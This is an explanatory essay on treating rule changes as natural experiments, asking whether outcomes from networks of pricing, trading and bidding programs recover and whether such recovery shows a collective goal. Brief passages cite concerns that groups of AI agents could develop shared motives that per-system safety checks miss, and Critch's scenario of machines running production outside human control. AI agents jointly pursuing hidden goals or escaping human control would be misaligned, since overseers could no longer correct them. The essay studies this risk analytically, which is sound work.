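# Rule changes as natural experiments on whether algorithm-driven outcomes persist

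## What is a rule-change test of algorithm-driven outcomes?

A rule-change test is a way to study results that many interacting computer programs produce together. An observer picks a measurable result, such as the average profit margin in a market where software sets the prices. When a new law or platform policy blocks the usual way of producing that result, the observer tracks whether the result falls and whether it later recovers. Observers can run such tests on stock exchanges, online shops, advertising systems and forums where language-model agents post. Some observers treat a recovery by a different method as a sign that the programs jointly pursue a goal, which is a much stronger claim than that the result recovered.

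### Twenty sellers and a ban

Twenty sellers on an online marketplace might offer the same phone charger and each use a program to set the price. The programs come from different suppliers and nobody coordinates them, but each one reacts to what the others do. They form a *network of automated agents*, meaning many programs, often with different owners, whose actions affect one another.

An *outcome* is a measurable result of the whole network. Here it is the average profit margin, which is 30% of the sale price. No single seller could keep the average at that level, because a seller who charged much more than the other nineteen would lose its customers.

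A *route* is the set of actions or channels through which the network produces the outcome. In this market, every program checks the other nineteen prices each minute and matches any cut. A seller who cuts therefore gains almost nothing, because customers soon have no reason to switch sellers. So hardly anyone cuts, and the margin stays high.

A *rule change* is a new law, market rule, platform policy or shared instruction that blocks a route or makes it harder to use. For example, a government might ban automatic price matching, so that from 1 June no pricing program may use a rival's listed price. Four things could then happen to the margin.

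| Pattern | Margin before | One month after | One year after | Route in use after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting fall | 30% | 20% | 20% | None that restores the margin |
| Re-emergence | 30% | 20% | 28% | A new one that the ban does not cover |
| Immediate substitution | 30% | 29% | 29% | Another one, in use since the first day |
| Same-route recovery | 30% | 20% | 28% | Price matching, as before |

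The government hoped for this lasting fall. Without matching, a seller who cuts its price wins customers for a while, so sellers cut their prices and the margin settles at 20%.

*Re-emergence* means that the outcome falls after a rule change and then moves back towards its old level by a route the rule does not block. For example, each program, cut off from rivals' prices, might start using its owner's sales figures instead. A sharp drop in sales probably means that a rival has undercut the owner, so the program responds with a week of low prices. After several such weeks, the sellers who started the price cuts have lost money from them, so cuts become rare again and the margin climbs to 28%. This does not break the ban, because no program uses a rival's listed price.

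In *immediate substitution*, the outcome barely falls because activity moves to another route at once. For example, the twenty sellers might already have subscribed to a service that recommends a price to each of them from their pooled sales data. On 1 June they switch to its recommendations, and the margin falls by only one point. In *same-route recovery*, which is probably easy to overlook, the outcome comes back by the old route because the rule weakened, lapsed or went unenforced. For example, the regulator might have had two inspectors and moved both to other work in the autumn.

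Re-emergence and same-route recovery have identical margins in the table. Nobody can tell them apart from the outcome alone; an observer has to find out which route the sellers are using. The line between re-emergence and immediate substitution depends partly on how often somebody measures. If the margin falls in June and is back by August, monthly figures show a fall and a return, while figures taken every December show a market that the ban hardly touched. (A flat line also fits a ban that everybody ignored from the first day, which is another reason to look at routes as well as margins.)

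### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Even the first fall, from 30% to 20%, is hard to interpret. The cause may be the ban, a rise in the wholesale price of chargers, or a new discount shop that opened in May. A before-and-after comparison in one market cannot separate these causes.

A *natural experiment* is a change that somebody made for reasons other than research and that affects only some units, so an observer can compare them with the rest. The units may be sellers, products, company shares, user accounts or whole countries. Those the rule covers are the affected group, and similar ones it doesn't cover are the comparison group.

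*Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Nobel Prize, 2021) describes a famous study of whether raising the minimum wage causes employers to cut jobs. In the early 1990s, New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Employment changes for many reasons, so New Jersey's figures alone could not show the effect of the rise. But the labour markets on either side of the border were similar, so the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey with those in eastern Pennsylvania. They found that the rise had no effect on the number of employees, contrary to what most economists then expected.

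*Difference-in-differences* is the arithmetic that usually goes with such a comparison. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it back to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. An analyst takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the comparison group. For the chargers, suppose that the same marketplace also runs in a neighbouring country that has no ban, with similar sellers and similar programs:

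| | Margin before the ban | Margin one month after |
|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 30% | 20% |
| Country without it | 28% | 25% |

The margin fell by 10 percentage points where the ban applied and by 3 points where it did not. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference, 7 points. The margin would have fallen by the other 3 points without the ban, perhaps because factory prices for chargers rose. The 7 points are an average over the twenty affected sellers, some of which may have lost much more or nothing.

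The method assumes that the two countries' margins would have changed by the same amount if nobody had passed a ban, even if they started at different levels. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. It is weaker than assuming random assignment, which would be wrong because governments do not choose at random where to change their rules. Baker and colleagues use the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, as their running example. Four of the 22 states that expanded it in 2014 were in the South, compared with seven of the ten that had still not expanded it by 2024. Comparing death rates in the two groups in a single year would mix up the effect of insurance with everything else that distinguishes the South. Comparing *changes* in death rates removes differences that stay fixed over time, but differences that grow or shrink remain in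 the estimate.

Baker and colleagues also set out two conditions. First, the affected units must not have reacted to the rule before the "before" measurement. If the sellers heard about the ban in March and dropped price matching in April, a "before" margin measured in May already reflects the ban. Second, the rule must not affect the comparison group. If a software supplier rewrites its pricing program for the country with the ban and ships the same version to the comparison country, outcomes there no longer show what would have happened without the ban.

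To check whether an outcome has returned, the analyst repeats the subtraction at a later date. In the table of patterns, the affected country's margin was 28% a year after the ban, 2 points below its old level. If the comparison country's margin is 27% by then, 1 point below its old level, the outcome has returned, because only 1 of the original 7 points of effect is left. But if the comparison country's margin has risen 5 points to 33%, because a large rival that served both countries went bankrupt, the ban is still lowering the affected country's margin by 7 points, as it did in the first month. Somebody who watched only the affected country would wrongly report in the second case that the sellers had found a way round the ban.

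### Why outsiders wait for rules to change

The marketplace's owner could do without a rule-change test by reading the code of any programs that sellers hand over, or by switching off price matching for a randomly chosen half of the sellers and comparing the two halves. Researchers, journalists and most regulators can rarely do either.

Social media platforms tightly limit what outside researchers can test. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes them as "walled gardens" in which outsiders cannot alter the interface, recommendations or moderation, cannot get records of what users saw and did, and know little about how the platform's processes produce the results everybody sees. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes two very large experiments, one in which Meta altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users and another on Facebook, with 61 million people, about messages that encouraged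 voting. Work on that scale has generally needed the platform's access or cooperation. Independent researchers have partly overcome this limit with browser extensions, which reorder the posts that volunteers see without the platform's help. However, an extension changes only the screens of the people who install it. It cannot forbid a practice to every program in a market, which is the kind of change a rule-change test requires.

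Inside access would not solve everything either. Platforms routinely run A/B tests, which show one version of a feature to a random group of users and another to the rest. Drawing on a large randomised field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that the standard tests measure direct, short-term responses and miss what happens once users and the system have reacted to the change. It also notes, from earlier research, that such reactions can partly reverse an intervention's intended effect. Re-emergence is one such reaction. In the charger market, a two-week trial would have recorded the fall to 20% but ended well before the sellers' programs found their new route.

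A law or platform-wide policy has advantages that are hard to get otherwise. It covers everybody in the affected group, often stays in force for years, and has a public starting date. Prices and trading volumes are often public too, or an outsider can collect them. But the observer can't control how or when the rule changes. A government may pass several measures on the same day, or act only after margins have begun to fall, and a neighboring market may not be similar enough to serve as a comparison.

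### Two questions that need separate answers

If the charger margin returns because the agents adapted, it should recover relative to the comparison country while the old route stays closed. The new route should also leave traces: week-long price cuts that follow a drop in sales, start after 1 June and appear only where the ban applies. Without these traces, a failure of enforcement or a shift in the wider market could still explain the recovery.

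The adaptation does not by itself show that the network had a *collective goal*. A collective goal is one that an observer attributes to the network as a whole and that explains the network's behaviour better than its members' separate goals do. The alternative explanation is *separate incentives*, where each agent or its owner responds to its own rewards and the network has no goal of its own. Separate incentives easily explain the behaviour of the twenty sellers. Each program tries to earn money for its own owner, and a week of low prices discourages undercutting. This produces the high margin, even though neither any single program nor the group as a whole aims at it.

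*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. This definition depends only on behaviour, so the network does not need to have a mind. A group can also meet it without a leader, and even without objectives that its members share. Evidence can therefore bear on the second question, but a return to the old margin is only one of many behaviours that one would have to predict from the supposed goal.

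An outcome can be very hard to change even while this second question stays open. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. One of his examples is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Another is the pressure on competing companies to automate. If one company holds back, it falls behind and the rest continue. Both processes survive the loss of a member, although only the walkers have agreed on a goal. Critch doesn't treat such processes as agents because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth.

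People ask the second question about AI systems because of a risk described in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Groups of AI agents may come to act as single entities with motives distinct from those of their members, and people might not notice right away. Most current safety methods examine one system at a time, so they could all miss a goal that only the group had.

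## Why would an outcome that returns by a new route suggest a goal?

A woman walking to a shop finds the street closed and takes a side road to the same shop. Anyone watching will conclude that she was trying to reach the shop and that the first street was only a means of getting there. We reason the same way about a network when we infer a collective goal from an outcome that re-emerges. In the charger market, the ban ends price matching, the margin returns through week-long price cuts, and an observer concludes that the margin was the market's goal all along. Psychologists and philosophers have studied inferences of this kind about individual creatures and machines since the nineteenth century, and the counterexamples they found apply to networks too.

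### Romeo, the filings and the frog

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo on his way to Juliet. Both take the shortest path when nothing is in the way. When a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings stay pressed against it, although they could reach the magnet by going round the card's edge. Romeo would climb a wall or find a way round it to reach Juliet. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which searches until it finds the rim and swims out. He described what Romeo and the frog have in common as "the fixed end, the varying means", and made it his criterion for the presence of mind.

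James also reported an experiment that closely resembles a rule-change test. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Pflüger and the writer Lewes argued that a simple trigger mechanism would only have moved the right stump through the air, which does sometimes happen. Since the frog tried another means, they concluded that it was acting in order to remove the acid. James declined to say whether their conclusion followed. He also warned that a useful result is weak evidence of purpose, because digestion and plant growth have useful results that most people attribute to automatic mechanism.

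The headless frog makes it harder to infer a goal from a change of route, because it changes route too but can hardly want anything in the way that Romeo does. Its wiping would look the same whether the spinal cord has purposes of its own, as Pflüger and Lewes thought, or the frog's nerves simply include a second reflex that takes over when the first one fails.

### Persistence, plasticity and the marble in the bowl

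In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, attributes this interest partly to the spread of machines such as thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. A missile pursuing its target behaves rather like a falcon pursuing its prey, and the philosophers wanted an account that covered both. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe two early attempts. Gerd Sommerhoff required that a system modify its behaviour to attain its target, and Richard Braithwaite proposed that it move towards its goal under a variety of circumstances.

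Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, used two properties to describe goal-directed systems. A system has *plasticity* if it can reach an outcome from different starting positions or by alternative paths. It has *persistence* if it makes compensating changes when a disturbance would otherwise prevent the outcome. A standard example is the system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it.

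Re-emergence seems to show both properties. In the charger market, the ban is the disturbance, the programs' switch to sales figures is the compensating change, and the week of low prices is the alternative path. On this account, it doesn't matter that nobody built the twenty programs to keep the average margin at 30%. As Tugby explains, philosophers in this tradition say goal-directedness depends on how a system works now, so a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

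But very simple things also show persistence and plasticity. If you flick a marble resting at the bottom of a bowl, it rolls back whichever side you send it up and, within limits, however hard you flick it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, quotes Nagel's admission that both properties occur in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. A definition that covered all of those processes would make the term "goal-directed" uninformative.

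Nagel answered by requiring that the variables involved be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so cut its supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No law of nature connects the two, and they move together only because somebody linked them. The marble doesn't meet this requirement, because its distance from the bottom of the bowl determines the force that pulls it back, given gravity and the bowl's shape.

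Bedau tries out several readings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

- Perhaps at least two independent variables must govern the system. But then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because its motion depends on gravity and on the temperature, which changes the length of the band.
- Perhaps there must be two independent *restoring* forces. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two.
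- Perhaps the restoring forces must also be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the kidneys and muscles too, since each responds only to the blood and neither responds to the other.
- Perhaps, as with the governor, the system's own structure must create the link between disturbance and correction. But if you smash the bowl, the marble no longer rolls back, so its link depends on structure as well.

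Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive, value-free condition will separate the two kinds of system.

The charger market would probably meet Nagel's requirement. A week of low prices follows a drop in sales because of how the programs work, not because a law of nature requires it. But if Bedau is right, meeting the requirement proves little.

There is a better reason for taking re-emergence more seriously than the marble. Nagel's definition of plasticity allows *either* different starting positions *or* alternative paths, and the marble is much better at the first. Stand a strip of card across the bowl and the marble will stop against it, just as the filings do. A rule change is more like the card than like the flick. So a margin that returns after a ban has passed a harder test than one that returns after a jump in wholesale prices. (The test is still not decisive. A stream will often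 find another channel when somebody dams it, and few people would say that the stream has a goal.)

A system may also have a goal that it never reaches. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its crouching fits equally well with waiting for a mouse or waiting for a bird. To tell these apart, we could ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this test either run into counterexamples or become empty. For networks, a rule change lets us observe what happens in one such hypothetical case. But a lasting fall in the margin wouldn't show that the market had no goal, because it may have had one and failed to reach it.

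### How Lee and McShea measured it

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and asked whether persistence and plasticity could be measured. Their measure of persistence is how much more often something moves towards the goal than chance would produce. An observer counts all the moves, $N$, and the moves that reduce the distance to the goal, $G$. The observer also works out $R$, the probability that a random move from the same place would reduce the distance. Persistence is then

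$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

Something that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and something that moves at random scores about 0. On an open line, $R$ is 0.5. It can be higher where the surroundings restrict movement away from the goal. For example, a bacterium at the edge of a dish tends to move towards food in the middle whether or not the food attracts it, because it can't go outwards.

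Plasticity is $Q = 1/S$, where $S$ is the slope of a line relating path length to starting distance. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre to the path, $Q$ is 1. If it adds five, $Q$ is 0.2.

Lee and McShea first demonstrated their measures on recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where an attractive chemical became more concentrated towards one end. They checked each bacterium's position every half second and calculated persistence separately for different parts of the channel. In one part, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of about 0.045. Most of the channel gave similar values. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on which of two lines across the channel they treated as the goal.

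In the second demonstration, a person searched 40 times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by sliding one finger along a grid on the plate. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances. It was clearly higher within about ten centimetres of the source, roughly the distance at which the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.18.

So the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two parts that can vary separately. They do not treat the results as a comparison between the two species, because the set-ups were too different.

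In the second demonstration, the finger moved towards the source more often than the formula's chance level even where the person could not feel any heat. Lee and McShea think this happened because the person could see the edges of the plate and preferred to explore away from them. This matters for networks because a positive score can come from something unrelated to sensing the goal.

An analyst could calculate the same number for the charger market. Suppose the margin moves twelve times in the year after its first fall, nine of them upwards. If a random move were equally likely to go either way, persistence would be (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, far above the typical bacterial score. But a marble sinking through honey to the bottom of a bowl would score a perfect 1. Lee and McShea say that their measures cannot identify a goal-directed system, and they set no score above which a system counts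 as goal-directed. The measures are for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and the observer has to know where the goal is before counting moves.

Two other limits matter for rule changes. The result means little if conditions change dramatically partway through, as they do under a ban, so the analyst would have to start counting after the ban took effect. More importantly, neither demonstration blocked a path. Nagel's plasticity included alternative paths, but $Q$ depends only on how far away something starts. A high score on both measures therefore would not show whether the system could find another route once the first was closed, which is the ability that re-emergence seems to reveal.

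### From single creatures to groups

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe (1968) used the term *equifinality*, which he took from the psychologist Fritz Heider, for cases where the same end comes about in various ways. He treated it as a feature of *functional explanation*, which explains a social arrangement partly by its own consequences. In the seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), an instructor comments that if several means lead to one consequence, none of them has priority in the explanation. The consequence explains why that set of means exists, even if chance determines which of them people use.

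Stinchcombe also suggested that if people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for an arrangement, and it keeps working when those reasons don't apply, some consequence they haven't recognised is probably keeping it going. In the charger market, one seller might say that the week of low prices clears old stock, and another that it came as a default setting. If both still run the low-price week after the stock has gone and the supplier has changed the default, the high margin it protects becomes a better explanation.

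However, a functional explanation requires only some process, intentional or not, that carries the effect back to its cause. Jon Elster and G. A. Cohen later disputed how much of that process an explanation must describe. The same seminar notes give the example of competition between firms, where firms with profitable habits survive even if nobody adopted those habits for profit. Stinchcombe counted ordinary motives as just one type of functional explanation. So equifinality may indicate a goal or one of several other processes that keep a consequence in place.

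Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes closer to networks of software. In his example of a group walking to a restaurant, a straggler catches up, and the others follow whoever is in front and choosing the path. Different people may lead at different times, and the process is "agent-agnostic" because these roles are interchangeable. Critch applies the idea to fictional histories of an automated economy. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another, but in both, firms that hold back fall behind and machines end up running production outside human control.

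Critch thinks such a process is probably robust because of a *control loop*, a process that responds to a departure from some state by pushing back towards it. In his stories, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Someone who has found the loop can predict the outcome without knowing the route, which is very close to predicting that the outcome will return by a new route. But the stories are illustrations, not evidence. They also vary who takes each step and in what order, whereas a rule change bars everyone from a step at once.

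Critch offers an informal definition for readers who want to view these processes as agents. The process must run on a set of "host" agents, have a boundary that cuts across theirs without coinciding with any one of them, and tend to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of the hosts. The charger market could well qualify, since it includes parts of twenty sellers' businesses and the margin would hardly move if one of them closed. But Critch recommends against using the definition this way, and would rather people looked for control loops that no single agent contains.

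Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* without mentioning goals or agents. Such a system tends to move from any of a wide range of starting arrangements to a much smaller set of target arrangements, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. Flint's example is a building crew in a sealed site with materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls overnight, the crew puts them back. A table of moving billiard balls does not qualify, because the balls come to rest somewhere else if you move one of them.

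For Flint, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does qualify, although Nagel wanted to exclude this case. Flint ranks systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can withstand and how large those disturbances can be. A barrier across the slope stops the ball. If the valley also contains a robot that is trying to get the ball to the bottom, the robot lifts it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone. On this scale, a network that shows re-emergence ranks above one that recovers only from ordinary shocks.

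Returning to an outcome by a new route doesn't make the network an agent, however. *The ground of optimization* treats optimizing systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents. A tree is an optimizing system, since it can grow a new trunk after somebody cuts it down, but Flint does not count it as an agent. The essay links agency more closely to *retargetability*, which means that a very small change can give a system a new target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball uphill, but no tiny change will make a ball on its own roll to a different place.

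### The argument, step by step

With these ideas in hand, the inference from re-emergence to a collective goal can be set out in full:

1. After the rule change, the outcome fell and then moved back towards its old level.
2. It came back by a route that the rule did not block, while the old route stayed closed.
3. This was no coincidence, because something in the network pushes the outcome back when a disturbance moves it.
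4. The outcome therefore helps to explain which routes the network uses.
5. A system that keeps reaching an outcome by whatever routes are open has that outcome as its goal.
6. The goal belongs to the network as a whole, and not just to its members separately.

If all six are true, the network pursues the outcome. The first two are questions of measurement, and the table lists each author's position on the other four.

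| Step | Support | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Something pushes the outcome back | Critch, who expects a control loop behind any robust process | Lee and McShea found movement towards a target that the person could not yet sense |
| 4. The outcome helps to explain the routes | Stinchcombe | Elster, who wants to see the feedback process |
| 5. The system has a goal | James, Braithwaite and Sommerhoff; Nagel, if the variables are independent | Bedau rejects Nagel's condition; Flint's wider class includes balls and trees |
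| 6. The goal is the network's own | Critch's informal definition of an agent | Critch advises against using it |

Step 3 is hard to establish from a single rule change. The physiologists could repeat the acid test on frog after frog, and Lee and McShea had more than 20,000 bacterial moves for almost every part of the channel, but a government usually bans a practice only once. One return could easily be luck, and the case for step 3 would be much stronger if the margin came back after several different bans, each time by a different route.

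Step 5 depends on what "goal" means. If the word is broad enough to cover a thermostat, we can accept the step for a great many systems, but the conclusion is then no more alarming than saying that a thermostat has a goal. James meant an idea of the end that guides the choice of means, and showing that a system has a goal in that sense requires evidence about what happens inside it.

This literature, which mostly concerns single organisms and machines, supports step 6 the least. The definition of collective agency from Jørgensen and colleagues could support it, but only if treating the network as goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. In the charger market, steps 3 to 5 could be true of each program separately, with its owner's revenue as the goal, and step 6 would still be false.

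## What makes outcomes return when no collective goal exists?

Economists have seen outcomes return in stock and advertising markets where nobody suspected a collective goal, and can often explain why. Some markets settle at the only level where no trader would gain by acting differently. In others, bidders learn, losing firms close, or engineers rewrite their programs. Each mechanism undermines a different step in inferring a collective goal from an outcome's return, so it matters which one caused the return.

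### A fee and a rebate that cancel out

Traders on an electronic exchange can post an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, or accept an offer someone else has posted. The industry calls those who post offers *makers* and those who accept them *takers*. Many exchanges charge takers a fee and pass most of it on to makers as a rebate.

Suppose a share is worth $10 and a maker offers to sell one for $10.01. The taker pays a fee of 0.3 cents, the maker gets a rebate of 0.2 cents, and the exchange keeps the difference. Then the exchange raises both the fee and the rebate by 0.1 cent.

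| In cents | Before | After the fees change | After the price adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted selling price | 1,001.0 | 1,001.0 | 1,000.9 |
| Taker's fee | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Maker's rebate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Taker pays in total | 1,001.3 | 1,001.4 | 1,001.3 |
| Maker receives in total | 1,001.2 | 1,001.3 | 1,001.2 |

At first, makers earn 0.1 cent more on each sale and takers pay 0.1 cent more. But makers compete for takers, and a maker that lowers its price to 1,000.9 cents still receives as much as it did before the rule change. Once the other makers match that price, the *half-spread* (the gap between the quoted price and the share's value) has narrowed from 1 cent to 0.9, and makers receive and takers pay the same net amounts as before the change.

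The same example run backwards is a case of re-emergence. If a regulator cancels the increase, makers lose 0.1 cent a share and then recover it by widening the half-spread from 0.9 cents to 1 cent. Their income has fallen and come back by a route that the regulator left open. (If quotes moved in the same second as the fees, it would be immediate substitution.)

Colliard and Foucault (2011), in *Trading Fees and Efficiency in Limit Order Markets*, worked out why the split between fee and rebate should not matter. In their model, buyers and sellers arrive one at a time and have one period in which to trade. A buyer values the share at $v_H$ and a seller values it at $v_L$. The buyer accepts an offer only if the deal, after the taker's fee $f_t$, leaves her at least as well off as her best alternative, which is worth $W$ to her. The highest price she will accept is therefore

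$$A = v_H - f_t - W$$

A seller who posts this price and pays the maker's fee $f_m$, which is negative when it is a rebate, gains

$$A - f_m - v_L = (v_H - v_L) - (f_t + f_m) - W$$

The seller's gain depends on the two fees only through their sum. The same is true of $W$, because the buyer's alternatives are trades of the same kind or a deal with an outside dealer who charges no fee. So if the exchange moves a charge from makers to takers without changing the total, the posted price changes but everyone's gain stays the same.

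*Pricing Liquidity in Electronic Markets*, Foucault's review for the British government, gives figures for a market where the exchange keeps 0.07 cents a share. If takers pay all of it, the quoted spread between buying and selling prices is 19.916 cents. If takers pay 0.3 cents and makers receive 0.23, the spread is 19.456 cents. In both cases, a taker who buys and then sells a share loses 20.056 cents, including fees.

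The Toronto Stock Exchange made a change of this kind on 1 October 2005, and *Subsidizing Liquidity* (Malinova and Park, 2015) used it to test the theory. Until then, takers had paid 0.02% of the value of each trade and makers had paid nothing. For shares that also traded on two American exchanges, NASDAQ and AMEX, Toronto began charging takers 0.4 cents a share and paying makers 0.275 cents. Other shares kept the old system with a slightly lower fee. Malinova and Park matched each of 65 affected companies with an unaffected one of similar share price, size and competition between brokers. For 22 of the 65, the exchange's total charge hardly changed, so any effect should have come from how the charge was split between takers and makers.

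*Subsidizing Liquidity* reports the results for those 22 in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the share price. Compared with the matched companies, the spread that takers faced narrowed by 11.0 points. The new fee added about 9.6 points to takers' costs, offsetting most of that gain. Including fees, their costs fell by only 1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. That estimate has a standard error of 5.6 points, so takers' true costs could easily have moved by several points in either direction.

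Makers' revenue, including rebates, rose by 9.2 points, which the theory does not predict. Malinova and Park trace the gain to small investors, who usually pay their broker a flat commission and never see the exchange's fee. These investors saw only a narrower spread, so they accepted posted offers more often. Makers lose money when a taker knows something they don't, because the price soon moves against them. Those losses shrank as the share of less-informed takers grew. An analyst in Toronto would therefore have found a return to the earlier outcome when tracking takers' costs, but a lasting change when tracking makers' revenue.

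Foucault identifies other obstacles to full cancellation. Exchanges set a smallest price step, so where prices move in whole cents, nobody can quote 1,000.9 cents. American rules also send orders to the exchange with the best *posted* price, whatever fee it adds. UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates* describes a NASDAQ experiment that changed fees and rebates while keeping the exchange's net fee constant. The research it reports found that rebates created "deeper but slower markets", so the split between fees and rebates mattered there too. Equilibrium can restore an outcome mostly but not fully, and an incomplete recovery by a goal-seeking network would look the same.

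### Bidders who learn separately

When somebody opens a web page, an exchange often auctions the advertising space on it within milliseconds, and programs bid on behalf of advertisers. For years most exchanges ran *second-price auctions*, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders in these auctions do best by bidding exactly what the space is worth to them. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid. Bidders then do best to *shade*, or bid less than the space is worth to them, because they gain nothing if they win by bidding its full value.

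Suppose two advertisers each value a thousand views at an amount equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $6. The higher value averages $4 and the lower averages $2. In a second-price auction, the publisher, which owns the website, receives $2 on average. If it switches to a first-price auction and both advertisers keep bidding their full values, it receives $4 on average. But each advertiser does best by bidding half its value, and once both do so, the publisher's average falls back to $2.

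This is an instance of the *revenue equivalence theorem*. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), the theorem predicts equal average revenue when bidders' values are independent and every bidder follows an equilibrium strategy worked out in advance. Such bidders would shade their bids from the first day, so revenue would never reach $4. Any temporary jump therefore suggests that real bidders needed time to adjust.

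Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, looked for such a jump in data from Xandr, a large advertising exchange where publishers switched to first-price auctions in four batches. For each batch, they compared the average price of the advertising space it sold with the price at publishers that had not yet switched. They used both ordinary difference-in-differences and a *synthetic* version, which gives more weight to the comparison publishers and earlier weeks that most resemble the affected ones. The table gives figures from the July 2026 version of the study.

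| Date and size of batch | Jump, ordinary method | Jump gone after | Jump, synthetic method | Jump gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, 160 publishers | 73% | Still there at 60 days | 43% | Still there at 10 weeks |
| September 2019, 44 publishers | 34% | About 60 days | 25% | About 10 weeks |
| April 2020, 15 publishers | 41% | About 30 days | 25% | About 15 weeks |
| June 2020, 1 publisher | 63% | About 30 days | No clear jump | Not applicable |

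Goke and colleagues think that bidders shaded too little at first and gradually learned to shade more. The two middle batches support this best, although in some specifications the 2019 price crept up again after ten weeks, and the researchers could not find out why. The last batch had only one publisher, so almost any pattern would fit. As a check, they repeated the ordinary analysis with pretend switches dated a year before the real ones, and three of the four showed no significant effect.

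They also considered whether advertisers with fixed budgets could explain the result, since spending the same sum on fewer views would raise the price of each view. The number of views sold did fall in the 2019 batch, but total spending fell too, so fixed budgets can't fully explain the result.

In this case, the bidders' discount, the difference between what a view is worth to the winner and what the winner pays, fell and then came back. The second-price rule had provided this discount automatically. After the switch, bidders obtained it by shading their bids, which didn't require knowing what other bidders were doing. If a program still wins most of its auctions after bidding slightly less, it will keep lowering its bids. If enough programs do this, the old price returns, even though publishers would prefer the higher one.

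### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in market experiments with programs that made bids and offers at random. Unlike bidders who learn, these programs were not designed to improve their results. In the best-known version, their only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped them from paying more than a good was worth to them or selling it for less than it had cost. This constraint was enough to bring *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest gain available, "close to 100 percent". Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

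In a small example, one buyer values a good at $10, another values it at $4, and the only seller paid $3 for it. Efficiency is highest if the $10 buyer gets the good. Each buyer bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the seller accepts the higher bid if it covers her cost. The $10 buyer gets the good in about 89% of sales, because most of that buyer's possible bids are above the other's maximum. Neither buyer tries to outbid the other, so this result comes entirely from the limit on what each can bid and the rule that the higher bid wins.

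*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the 1993 results and found that they depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the market's procedure. The original finding is therefore less general, and a small change in procedure could eliminate an outcome that had looked robust.

Two different sets of rules could produce nearly the same outcome even if no trader responds to anything. However, traders who act at random do not adapt, so market structure alone cannot explain why an outcome falls and comes back months later. The delay must come from something slower, such as the time owners take to connect their programs to another marketplace.

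### Firms that close and firms that arrive

The members of a network can change even if no member changes its behaviour. In the charger market, suppose rent, staff and advertising cost a typical seller 28% of the sale price. When the ban on price matching pushes the margin down to 20%, most sellers lose money on every charger, and some close. The remaining sellers face fewer rivals, so the margin rises until it covers the 28% and the closures stop. If it rose well above that level, new sellers would enter the market and their competition would lower it again. The margin returns to about 28% even though the code of every surviving program hasn't changed.

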